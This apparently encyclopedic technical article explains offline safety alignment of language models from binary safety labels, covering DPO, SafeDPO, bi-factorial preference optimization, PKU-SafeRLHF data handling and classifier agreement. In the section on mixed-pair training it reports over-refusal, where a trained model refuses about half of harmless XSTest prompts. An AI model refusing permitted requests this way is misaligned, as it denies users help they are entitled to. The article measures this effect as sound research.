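# Offline Safety Alignment from Binary Safety Labels, Without a Separate Cost Model

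## Preference training and why it needs a safety signal

Offline safety alignment from binary labels is a group of methods for fine-tuning a language model to answer usefully without producing harmful text. Each training prompt has two candidate responses. Annotators, who may be people or other models, mark which response is more helpful and separately label each one safe or unsafe. "Offline" means the model learns from this fixed dataset and generates no new responses during training. Most published experiments use open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and one family of datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. It is not yet known how well the results carry over to much larger models or other kinds of harm.

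The *helpfulness winner* of a pair is the response that annotators judged more helpful, regardless of safety, and the other response is the *helpfulness loser*. The *safety label* h of a response is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A *mixed pair* has one safe and one unsafe response.

In mixed pairs, the helpfulness and harmlessness marks can favor different responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete, well-organized answer. The second is more helpful because it does more of what the user asked, but the refusal is less harmful. A training method that uses only the helpfulness mark will raise the probability of the harmful answer, because its data contain no signal against it.

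### From preferences to a loss

For years, the usual way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fit a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, to the annotators' choices, then train the language model to write responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Most of the safety methods build on their method, DPO.

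It starts from an assumption about annotators, the Bradley–Terry model. Every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these chances.

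Next comes the goal of training. The model π should earn a high reward on average, but it should not drift far from the *reference model* π_ref, the frozen model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

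This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, even small differences in reward change the probabilities a lot. Suppose the reference model has only two responses to the serial-killer question, the refusal with probability 70% and the detailed answer with 30%, and annotators prefer the detailed answer 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a reward difference of about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the best model multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by e² ≈ 7.4, raising its probability from 30% to 76%.

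Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the *log-ratio gap*: how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of one response than of the other, relative to the reference model. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and a model π_θ in training,

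$$g_\theta(x,y_w,y_l) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Researchers have since published many variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the part of this loss they change, such as the input data or the form of the constraint.

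### The loss for one pair

In the serial-killer pair from earlier, the detailed answer is the winner because annotators found it more helpful. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so magnitudes in the tens or hundreds of nats are normal. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Change |
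|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer (winner) | −120 | −114 | +6 |
| Refusal (loser) | −60 | −64 | −4 |

At the first training step the two models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. Later the gap is 6 − (−4) = 10 nats. With β = 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues use in the experiments described below, the loss is −log σ(1) ≈ 0.313. Judged by the loss, training has gone well, but the detailed answer is now about 400 times as probable as it was at the start, and the refusal is about 1/55 as probable.

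If we change only the order of the pair, so that the refusal counts as the winner, the same model has a gap of −10 nats and a loss of −log σ(−1) ≈ 1.313, and the next update moves it in the opposite direction.

The size of each update also depends on the gap. For every pair, the gradient raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with weight β·σ(−β·gap). With β = 0.1, the σ term is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a gap of +10 and 0.73 at −10, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly count most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

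The loss depends only on the gap, so it can be low even if the winner has not become more probable. If the detailed answer had lost 2 nats and the refusal 12, the loss would still be 0.313.

### What happens to safety without the labels

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. They fine-tuned it on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs, to get a reference model. They then trained the reference model with DPO on different selections of the same data. The table gives the *harmless ratio*, the share of a model's responses that an evaluator judges safe, on the dataset's test prompts and on the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. The evaluator was a separate scoring network for the test prompts and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for XSTest. Kim and colleagues scaled helpfulness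 so that the reference model scores 0 and the model trained on helpfulness alone scores 10.

| DPO training data | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio, test prompts | Harmless ratio, XSTest unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 45.49% | – |
| All pairs, more helpful response wins | 10 | 37.59% | 14.5% |
| As above, minus pairs with an unsafe winner | 9.08 | 49.75% | 26.5% |
| All pairs, less harmful response wins | 0.52 | 75.69% | 81.5% |

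Training on helpfulness alone lowered the model's safety by eight points on the test prompts. With GPT-4 as a second judge, the drop was almost ten points, from 53.01% to 43.36%. The simplest fix is to discard pairs in which the preferred response is unsafe, but this still leaves half of the responses unsafe. Filtering stops training from rewarding those unsafe preferred responses but doesn't penalize them. Training on harmlessness alone improves safety far more but loses nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

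One way to train a model to be both helpful and safe is to mix a helpfulness dataset with a safety dataset. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this with Mistral-7B in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, using 30,000 pairs of each kind. The preferred response was the more helpful one in the helpfulness data and the safer one in the safety data. On prompts written to draw out harmful text, only 39.71% of the model's responses were harmless. A model trained only on the safety data reached 96.91%, but it scored 4.34 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, while the model trained on both scored 14.71. Surprisingly, the model trained on both produced a smaller share of harmless responses than one trained only on helpfulness data, which reached 62.94%. This comparison is rough because the helpfulness-only model was the public Zephyr-7b-beta, which had its own training recipe. Zhang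 and colleagues think the mixture biased the model towards the helpfulness data.

Neither result means that annotators prefer harmful responses. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human safety and preference judgements, found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and its safety mark. A helpfulness preference therefore indicates little about whether a response is harmful or safe, and on a dangerous prompt this lack of information is enough to do damage.

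How often the helpfulness and safety labels conflict also depends on what annotators take "helpful" to mean. Kim and colleagues discuss a user who asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. In PKU-SafeRLHF, replies that decline and suggest healthier ways to handle frustration are often labeled both safer and more helpful. In their own study, Kim and colleagues told five human raters to count such replies as unhelpful. Under that rule, the reference model was rated by far the most helpful of the three models compared, although only 43% of its responses were safe. A team whose annotators follow this literal definition of helpfulness should expect more conflicts than the public data contain.

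Plain DPO is nevertheless widely used for safety, according to *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also describes it as prone to severe overfitting. Developers can avoid the conflict by building the pairs themselves. For safety prompts, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs in which a refusal generated by the model is always preferred to the model's ordinary answer. This doesn't require a safety label on each response, but it does require new data, and it doesn't use the existing helpfulness comparisons for dangerous prompts.

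### Two ways to state the safety requirement

Including safety in the objective requires a measure of harm. Let c(x, y) be the cost of a response, positive if the response is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe. The safety label h records the sign of the cost, with h = 1 when c(x, y) > 0.

The *hard constraint* keeps the objective from above and forbids unsafe responses altogether:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y)\le 0 \;\;\text{for all } x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

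In other words, the model must assign probability zero to every response with h = 1, on every prompt. It can still favour the helpful responses among the safe ones.

Dai and colleagues start from this requirement, without the explicit KL term, but consider it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, since it covers every response the model might give. They replace it with an *expected-cost constraint*, which limits only the average, here with a budget b:

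$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le b$$

A model can meet a budget for average cost and still give seriously harmful responses. Suppose nine responses in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, which satisfies a budget of zero because the very safe responses offset the harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that, late in fine-tuning under an expected-cost constraint, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, whereas a rival method that gives no credit for extra-safe responses left only a few. The rival method's developers made this comparison, but the arithmetic behind it is not in dispute.

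A yes/no safety label records the sign of the cost but not its size. The sign is all the hard constraint uses, but the expected-cost constraint also needs the size.

### The task

Those sizes come from a *cost model*, a separately trained network that scores how harmful a response is, with zero as the border between safe and unsafe. By Kim and colleagues' count, using one as Safe RLHF does requires six networks for training instead of two. It also requires sampling new responses from the model throughout training and repeatedly updating a multiplier that weights cost against reward.

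Several groups tried to simplify this procedure but kept part of it. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes an earlier method that trains first for helpfulness and then again for safety. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes another, which runs DPO on pairs relabelled by reward minus weighted cost, so it still needs both a reward model and a cost model to prepare the data.

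The stricter version of the task does without them. Given a reference model and records of the form

$$(x,\; y_w,\; y_l,\; h_w,\; h_l)$$

with a prompt, a helpfulness winner and loser, and a safety label for each, train a model that is both safe and helpful in a single offline stage.

Bi-factorial preference optimization (Zhang and colleagues, posted in August 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) turns the labels into a target number for the log-ratio gap and fits the gap to it. The τ in its papers corresponds to DPO's β. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, posted in May 2025 and published at ICLR 2026) keeps the DPO loss, reorders the pairs so that a safe response never ranks below an unsafe one, and adds a margin to mixed pairs. By September 2026, *Suan* (2026) listed the SafeDPO loss alongside DPO's as a standard starting point. Bregman Safety Optimization (Nguyen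 and colleagues, May 2026) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response and derives a family of losses from that change, including one of the SafeDPO type.

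## Preparing the data: preference pairs with safe and unsafe labels

SafeDPO, bi-factorial preference optimization and several simpler schemes can all start from the record introduced above, (x, y_w, y_l, h_w, h_l). Much of the difference between them is in how they handle each combination of the two safety labels, h_w and h_l.

### Four kinds of pair

Two yes/no labels give four combinations. Both responses can be safe, as when two answers to a cooking question differ only in clarity. The winner can be safe and the loser unsafe. For the pet-abuse question from the previous section, for example, annotators may prefer a reply that declines over one that explains the abuse. The serial-killer pair has an unsafe winner and a safe loser. Both responses can also be unsafe, as with two sets of burglary instructions, one more complete than the other.

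The table shows what five training schemes do with each kind of pair. "Keep" means the helpfulness winner stays the preferred response, "swap" means the loser takes its place, and "drop" means the pair leaves the training set. Bi-factorial preference optimization trains on every pair and gives each one a target for the log-ratio gap, which is the helpfulness winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. A negative target shifts probability towards the helpfulness loser. The targets are in nats and use the settings of Zhang and colleagues, including τ = 0.01. With τ = 0.1, they would be ten times smaller.

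| Kind of pair (h_w, h_l) | DPO on helpfulness | Filter out unsafe winners | SafeDPO | Bi-factorial target | Mixed pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe (0, 0) | keep | keep | keep | +50 | drop |
| Safe winner, unsafe loser (0, 1) | keep | keep | keep, add margin Δ | +100 | keep |
| Unsafe winner, safe loser (1, 0) | keep | drop | swap, add margin Δ | −100 | swap |
| Both unsafe (1, 1) | keep | drop | drop | −50 | drop |

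The last three schemes all favor the safe response in a mixed pair, whichever response the annotators found more helpful. When both responses are unsafe, SafeDPO drops the pair because its ideal model gives neither response any probability, while bi-factorial preference optimization uses the pair to push the model away from the more thorough answer.

### What PKU-SafeRLHF contains

Kim and colleagues use PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the small release of PKU-SafeRLHF. Each entry has a prompt, two responses, a safety label for each response, and marks showing which response is more helpful and which is safer. These fields cover everything the methods in the table need, though SafeDPO does not use the mark for the safer response.

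*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger release with 44,600 prompts and 265,000 labeled responses, about six per prompt. It adds 19 harm categories, from violence and cybercrime to copyright and animal abuse, and three severity levels. Minor harm is short-lived, and the person affected recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for government or professional intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and does lasting damage that takes national or international resources to repair. Binary-label methods use neither the categories nor the levels, but a team could use them to choose which pairs to train on or check by hand.

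The larger release also has 166,800 comparisons between responses, in two formats. Annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately in one format, and give a single overall ranking that weighs the two against each other in the other. SafeDPO and bi-factorial preference optimization need the separate helpfulness ranking, because using the overall ranking would count safety twice.

Ji and colleagues compared the two formats on three Alpaca models, which are Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions. With separate rankings, the trained version of the Llama 2 model beat the original on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 87.4%. With the single ranking, the figures were 88.6% and 84.3%. However, they trained with Safe RLHF on the separate rankings and with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback on the single one, so the training method may explain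 part of the gap.

Most of the prompts are synthetic. A 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model wrote 63.6% of them, and an uncensored version of WizardLM, another open model, wrote 14.0%. For each harm category, Ji and colleagues gave the prompt-writing model safety guidelines and examples, and asked it for increasingly severe requests. Smaller Alpaca models then answered each prompt once at default settings and ten times with more randomness, and a filter removed garbled and near-duplicate text. A team of 28 full-time workers and an AI system labeled the results together. Ji and colleagues report that this joint process gave more consistent labels than the one used for BeaverTails, their group's earlier dataset.

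The harmful responses come from lightly tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering direct harmful requests. This matters when training a different model, because a newer one may never produce such text and may fail in quite different ways. The dataset's license, CC BY-NC 4.0, rules out commercial use.

Ji and colleagues' tests of moderation tools partly show how common each kind of pair is. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost nothing in their test set, yet its outputs matched 53% of the labels, so roughly half of the responses there must be labeled safe and half unsafe. The share of mixed pairs is still unknown, because a dataset in which half of the responses are unsafe could consist entirely of mixed pairs or contain none.

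Before choosing a method, a team should count the exact shares, which takes one pass over the data. The share of pairs with two unsafe responses is the share SafeDPO will discard. The share with an unsafe winner and a safe loser shows how often helpfulness and safety conflict. If that share is tiny, SafeDPO's swap will change little, and most of its safety signal will come from pairs that plain DPO already orders correctly.

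The meaning of the label also needs checking, because the sources use opposite conventions. Kim and colleagues write 1 for an unsafe response, as in the table above. Zhang and colleagues write 1 for a safe one. Ji and colleagues use +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and in their harmlessness comparisons the "winner" is the more harmful response. The public files store the labels in two fields, `is_response_0_safe` and `is_response_1_safe`, where true means safe, so h is the opposite of the stored flag. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these fields to pick out mixed pairs.

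If someone copies the stored flags into h without inverting them, SafeDPO would treat the unsafe response as preferred in every mixed pair, drop every pair of safe responses and train on every pair of unsafe ones. This mistake is easy to miss because the code would run without errors and the loss would fall as usual. Reading a few dozen converted pairs is enough to catch it.

### Making labels where none exist

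A team with its own prompts, or a model whose failures differ from those in the public data, has to produce the labels itself. Zhang and colleagues did this without human annotators for Zephyr-7b-beta, a public chat model that had already gone through DPO on helpfulness data. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They took 9,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and had Zephyr write two responses to each.
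2. A harm classifier from the HarmBench project, built on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, labeled every response safe or unsafe.
3. They kept the prompts that had drawn out harmful responses, about 1,500 of the 9,000.
4. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses to the same prompt, ranked each remaining pair by helpfulness.

The third step leaves the set with no pairs in which both responses are safe. But it also means that all the harmful text comes from the model being trained, so the pairs target that model's own failures.

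Training on the set took about ten minutes on four A100 GPUs. Bi-factorial preference optimization raised the share of harmless responses to prompts written to draw out harm from 62.94% to 88.79%, while DPO raised it to 74.39%. The HarmBench classifier that labeled the training data also graded these results. If it consistently misses some type of harm, the model would have learned to treat that type as safe, and the evaluation would have missed it too. This problem affects the comparison between the two losses less, since both used the same labels and the same classifier for grading. A team should grade its own models with people or with a different classifier from the one that labeled its data.

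General helpfulness data have rankings but usually no safety labels. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 from UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked answers to ordinary instructions. They marked every UltraFeedback response as safe, reasoning that such data have usually gone through human filtering. Each training step used equal numbers of pairs from the two sources, so half the pairs in every step were assumed to be safe.

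Labeling every response in the general helpfulness data as safe takes little work, and for requests about spreadsheets or travel the label is probably right nearly all the time. But if a harmful answer is the helpfulness winner in one of these pairs, the loss raises its probability just as plain DPO would. Running a classifier over the data would catch some of these cases, but it would also flag some harmless answers, and each false alarm on a winner turns an ordinary helpfulness pair into one that favors the worse answer. With tens of thousands of mostly harmless pairs, false alarms could easily outnumber the harmful answers correctly flagged. A sensible compromise is to have people read only the flagged responses.

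### How often safety labels disagree

Nobody has a perfect set of safety labels to check others against, so the published figures measure how often two imperfect sources agree. That rate depends heavily on who is judging and what rules they use.

People working from a written policy agree fairly well on safety labels. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three annotators used the safety policy of the industry group MLCommons to label responses to nine types of attack prompt. Their agreement, measured by the statistic κ, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

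Automatic classifiers vary much more. Suleymanov and colleagues compared the verdicts of a range of classifiers with the existing labels on 180 items each from PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Some are models trained to detect harm, and others are general models with a judging prompt. In CourtGuard, their own system, two agents argue over a response with access to the policy text, and then a third agent gives a verdict.

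| Classifier | Agreement with PKU-SafeRLHF labels | Agreement with BeaverTails labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 87% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 50% |
| WildGuard | 84% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 87% | 57% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3-70B, simple judging prompt | 66% | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B, prompt that asks for reasoning | 88% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B, several agents voting | 93% | 71% |
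| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds | 89% | 75% |

With only 180 items, scores near 88% have a margin of error of about five points, so the ranking of the better classifiers on PKU-SafeRLHF means little. The larger gaps are informative. Changing the judging prompt raised the same Llama model's score from 66% to 88%, so the prompt matters at least as much as the choice of classifier. Llama Guard 3 looks like a good labeler on one dataset and little better than chance on the other. The BeaverTails scores imply that at least 70% of the sampled items are labeled unsafe, so most of the disagreements there are responses that people marked unsafe and the classifier marked safe.

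Some of these disagreements reflect different policies rather than labeling errors. Suleymanov and colleagues give an example from JailJudge, another safety dataset, which marks as safe a response that presents cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The response is unsafe under the MLCommons policy because it states false information as fact. Since a label's meaning depends on the policy behind it, a team that combines labels from two sources may be mixing different definitions of "safe."

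In an earlier test on PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues measured missed unsafe responses and wrongly flagged safe ones separately. The first Llama Guard caught 59% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% and wrongly flagged 10.7%. OpenAI's moderation service caught 5%. A classifier they trained on the dataset's own labels did best, catching 94% and wrongly flagging 7.7%, but it had learned the annotators' habits as well as their policy. When it also had to predict severity, it found only 47% of the minor cases, compared with 85% of the moderate ones. One would expect the line between safe and unsafe to be least clear for mild harm.

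For preference training, the error rate per pair matters more than the rate per response, because a pair is in the right row of the table only if both its labels are correct. If a classifier is right on 87% of responses and its mistakes are independent, both labels are right in only 76% of pairs. At 93% accuracy, both are right in 86% of pairs. The mistakes are probably not independent, since both responses answer the same prompt, but a team that relies on a single classifier can still expect a substantial share of its pairs to be in the wrong row.

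Some classifier mistakes matter more than others. Suppose one response in a pair is safe and the other is unsafe, but the classifier labels both safe. If the unsafe response was preferred for helpfulness, SafeDPO treats the pair as an ordinary helpfulness comparison and still prefers the harmful answer. If the safe response was preferred, the order is still correct, and SafeDPO loses only the extra margin it would have applied. Human review is therefore most useful for the responses preferred for helpfulness, especially those that two classifiers label differently.

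### Training on mixed pairs alone

The simplest way to use safety labels is to keep only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, mark the safe response as preferred, and train with an ordinary preference loss. This needs no helpfulness ranking and no new code.

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi tested an early version of this idea. They filtered PKU-SafeRLHF down to 47,077 pairs, each with a safe response as the winner and a less safe one as the loser. The less safe response isn't necessarily unsafe, so the set may include some pairs of two safe responses. They then trained Falcon 11B, the institute's own model, with eleven different losses.

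The table shows the starting model and four of the results. The safety score is the share of responses to about 14,000 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 judged safe. Attack success is the share of responses that were unsafe on about 31,000 prompts that use tricks such as jailbreaks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MATH tests it on competition math problems. IPO is a loss that fits the log-ratio gap to a fixed target, and robust DPO allows for errors in some preference labels.

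| Falcon 11B | Safety score | Attack success | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.42% | 45.60% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Robust DPO | 99.86% | 0.06% | 38.7% | 0.2% |
| IPO | 99.87% | 0.07% | 27.4% | 0.5% |
| Noise contrastive alignment | 97.97% | 3.47% | 37.1% | 1.5% |

Ten of the eleven losses brought the safety score above 95%. The eleventh, ORPO, is the only one that uses no reference model, and it reached 66.35%. Alami and colleagues conclude that preference training can be enough to make a model safe, with some loss of general ability, particularly in mathematics. They recommend noise contrastive alignment as the best compromise.

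The drop in the mathematics score is weak evidence that training made the model less capable, because the original model solved only 1.2% of the problems and its score could hardly fall. The fall in instruction-following under IPO, from 38.7% to 27.4%, is more serious. Scores on the other four benchmarks, which cover reasoning and knowledge, barely changed under any of the loss functions.

A bigger gap in the evaluation is that none of the tests counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Results above 99% could therefore come from a model that has become much less useful. The general benchmarks might not reveal this, because their questions look nothing like dangerous requests.

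Chua and colleagues measured this in 2026, using the same filter as a baseline for their own method. They randomly sampled 3,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with exactly one safe response and trained two instruction-tuned models on them with DPO at β = 0.1 for one pass, or about 188 steps. The attack score in the table is GPT-4o's rating of how far responses to four kinds of jailbreak comply with the harmful request, rescaled from 0 to 1. XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal, here the share of harmless requests that the model refuses outright. Capability is the average score on five general benchmarks.

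| Model | Attack score | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, CoCoNot | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.430 | 10.9% | 7.4% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.067 | 48.8% | 22.1% | 0.645 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before | 0.632 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after | 0.324 | 16.5% | 15.4% | 0.703 |

The Llama model became far more resistant to attack, but it also refused almost half of the XSTest prompts that are harmless but worded to sound dangerous. Average capability fell by only about two points, so a team that looked only at attacks and general benchmarks would have judged the training successful. The same 3,000 pairs had a smaller effect on Qwen, both on attack resistance and on refusals of harmless prompts. These results come from single training runs of a baseline that the experimenters had no special reason to tune. A lower learning rate or a larger β might have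 given a better balance.

The filter's effect also depended on the model from which DPO training started, so its effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, trains a model's internal representations so that recognizing harm leads to refusal. Adding DPO on the mixed pairs after HARC lowered Llama's attack score from 0.092 to 0.015 but raised Qwen's from 0.133 to 0.260.

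The filtered data can explain the over-refusal. In every mixed pair, the safe response is labeled as preferred, and on a dangerous prompt that response is often a refusal. The filter removes pairs in which both responses are safe, which could teach the model to prefer a good answer to a poor one when there is nothing to refuse. It also does not use the helpfulness ranking in the remaining pairs, so a curt refusal and a thoughtful redirection count equally as long as each is paired with an unsafe response. SafeDPO and bi-factorial preference optimization treat mixed pairs in much the same way, but they also train on pairs with two safe responses.

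## SafeDPO: reordering pairs and adding a safety margin

Kim and colleagues derive SafeDPO from the hard constraint, and the result is ordinary DPO with a few extra lines of code. They change the reward, work out which response in each pair would win under it, and rewrite the dataset to match.

### Deriving the method

The constraint is awkward to train against because it sits outside the objective. Kim and colleagues move it inside by giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity:

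$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } h = 0 \\ -\infty & \text{if } h = 1 \end{cases}$$

DPO's exact solution still holds with r_c in place of r. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r_c/β), and since exp(−∞) is zero, every unsafe response gets probability zero. The solution is undefined only if the reference model gives zero probability to every safe response to some prompt, because the normalizing sum Z(x) would then be zero. Kim and colleagues assume this never happens, which is reasonable because a model can nearly always refuse.

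In a small example from the conference poster by Kim and colleagues, a user says they are upset and might do something bad, and there are three possible responses. The probabilities and rewards below are invented, with β = 0.1.

| Response | Reference model | Reward | Best model, no constraint | Best model, hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to act on the feeling (unsafe) | 50% | 0.3 | 85% | 0% |
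| "I can't help with that" | 30% | 0 | 2.5% | 17% |
| Won't support harm, offers help with coping | 20% | 0.2 | 12.5% | 83% |

The constraint reduces the unsafe response's probability to zero and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion. The supportive reply is about five times as likely as the curt refusal in both of the last two columns, so helpfulness still determines the relative probabilities of safe responses.

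DPO would learn this model from the choices of annotators who judged responses by r_c. We can work out those choices from the safety labels and the real annotators' preferences. If one response is safe and the other unsafe, the hypothetical annotators would pick the safe one with probability σ(∞) = 1, however helpful the unsafe one was. If both are safe, r_c equals r, so the real annotators' choice stands. If both are unsafe, the difference in reward is −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined, but their order doesn't matter because the best model gives both zero probability.

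SafeDPO therefore keeps a pair if its winner is safe, swaps it if only the loser is safe, and drops it if both are unsafe (see the first table in the previous section). Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss on the rewritten records equals the loss on the imaginary annotators' choices, under assumptions examined in a later section.

### The algorithm

In practice, SafeDPO takes six steps:

1. Fine-tune the starting model on example responses and freeze a copy as the reference model.
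2. Convert the safety labels so that 1 means unsafe.
3. Apply the keep, swap and drop rule to every pair. When swapping two responses, swap their labels as well.
4. Compute the log-probability of each remaining response under the reference model, summing over the response's tokens and leaving out the prompt's. The data and the reference model never change, so this can be done once in advance.
5. For each training batch, compute the same log-probabilities under the model in training, and multiply the log-ratio gap by β to get u.
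6. Minimize −log σ(u) on pairs of safe responses and −log σ(u − Δ) on mixed pairs, where Δ is the safety margin.

In Python with PyTorch, the parts that differ from a standard DPO script are short:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def rewrite(x, y_w, y_l, h_w, h_l):
    if h_w == 1 and h_l == 1:
        return None                     # both unsafe: drop
    if h_w == 1:
        return x, y_l, y_w, 0, 1        # only the loser is safe: swap
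    return x, y_w, y_l, h_w, h_l        # the winner is safe: keep

def safedpo_loss(logp_w, logp_l, ref_w, ref_l, h_w, h_l,
                 beta=0.1, delta=10.0):
    u = beta * ((logp_w - ref_w) - (logp_l - ref_l))
    return -F.logsigmoid(u - delta * (h_l - h_w)).mean()
```

The easiest mistake is to swap the responses without swapping their labels. The margin then has the wrong sign on every swapped pair, and those pairs contribute almost nothing to training. You can catch this in the first batch, because u is zero before any update. Every mixed pair should then have a loss of about 10, and every pair of safe responses a loss of 0.693. A mixed pair with a loss near zero has its margin reversed.

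The rule has two published versions. In their May 2025 preprint, Kim and colleagues swapped pairs as above but kept pairs of two unsafe responses, ordered by helpfulness. The version published at ICLR drops those pairs. The ablation results are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which rule produced them. Dropping the pairs is better by the method's own logic, because keeping them trains the model to prefer the more helpful of two harmful answers.

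The name can also cause confusion. What Alami and colleagues call "Safe-DPO" is just the ordinary DPO from their Falcon experiments, with no margin.

### The safety margin

With Δ = 0, the safety labels affect training only through the order of the pairs. Kim and colleagues worried that the model would then give up unsafe responses slowly, so they added the margin to make fuller use of the labels:

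$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}}(\theta;\Delta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{T(\mathcal{D})}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)\Big], \qquad u = \beta\, g_\theta(x, y_w, y_l)$$

Here T(D) is the rewritten dataset, y_w and y_l are the responses in a rewritten pair, and h_w and h_l are their safety labels. The factor h_l − h_w is 1 on a mixed pair and 0 on a pair of safe responses.

The margin changes only the size of each update, not its direction. The weight on a mixed pair is β·σ(Δ − u), compared with β·σ(−u) in plain DPO. The table gives the σ factor at β = 0.1.

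| Log-ratio gap (nats) | Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |
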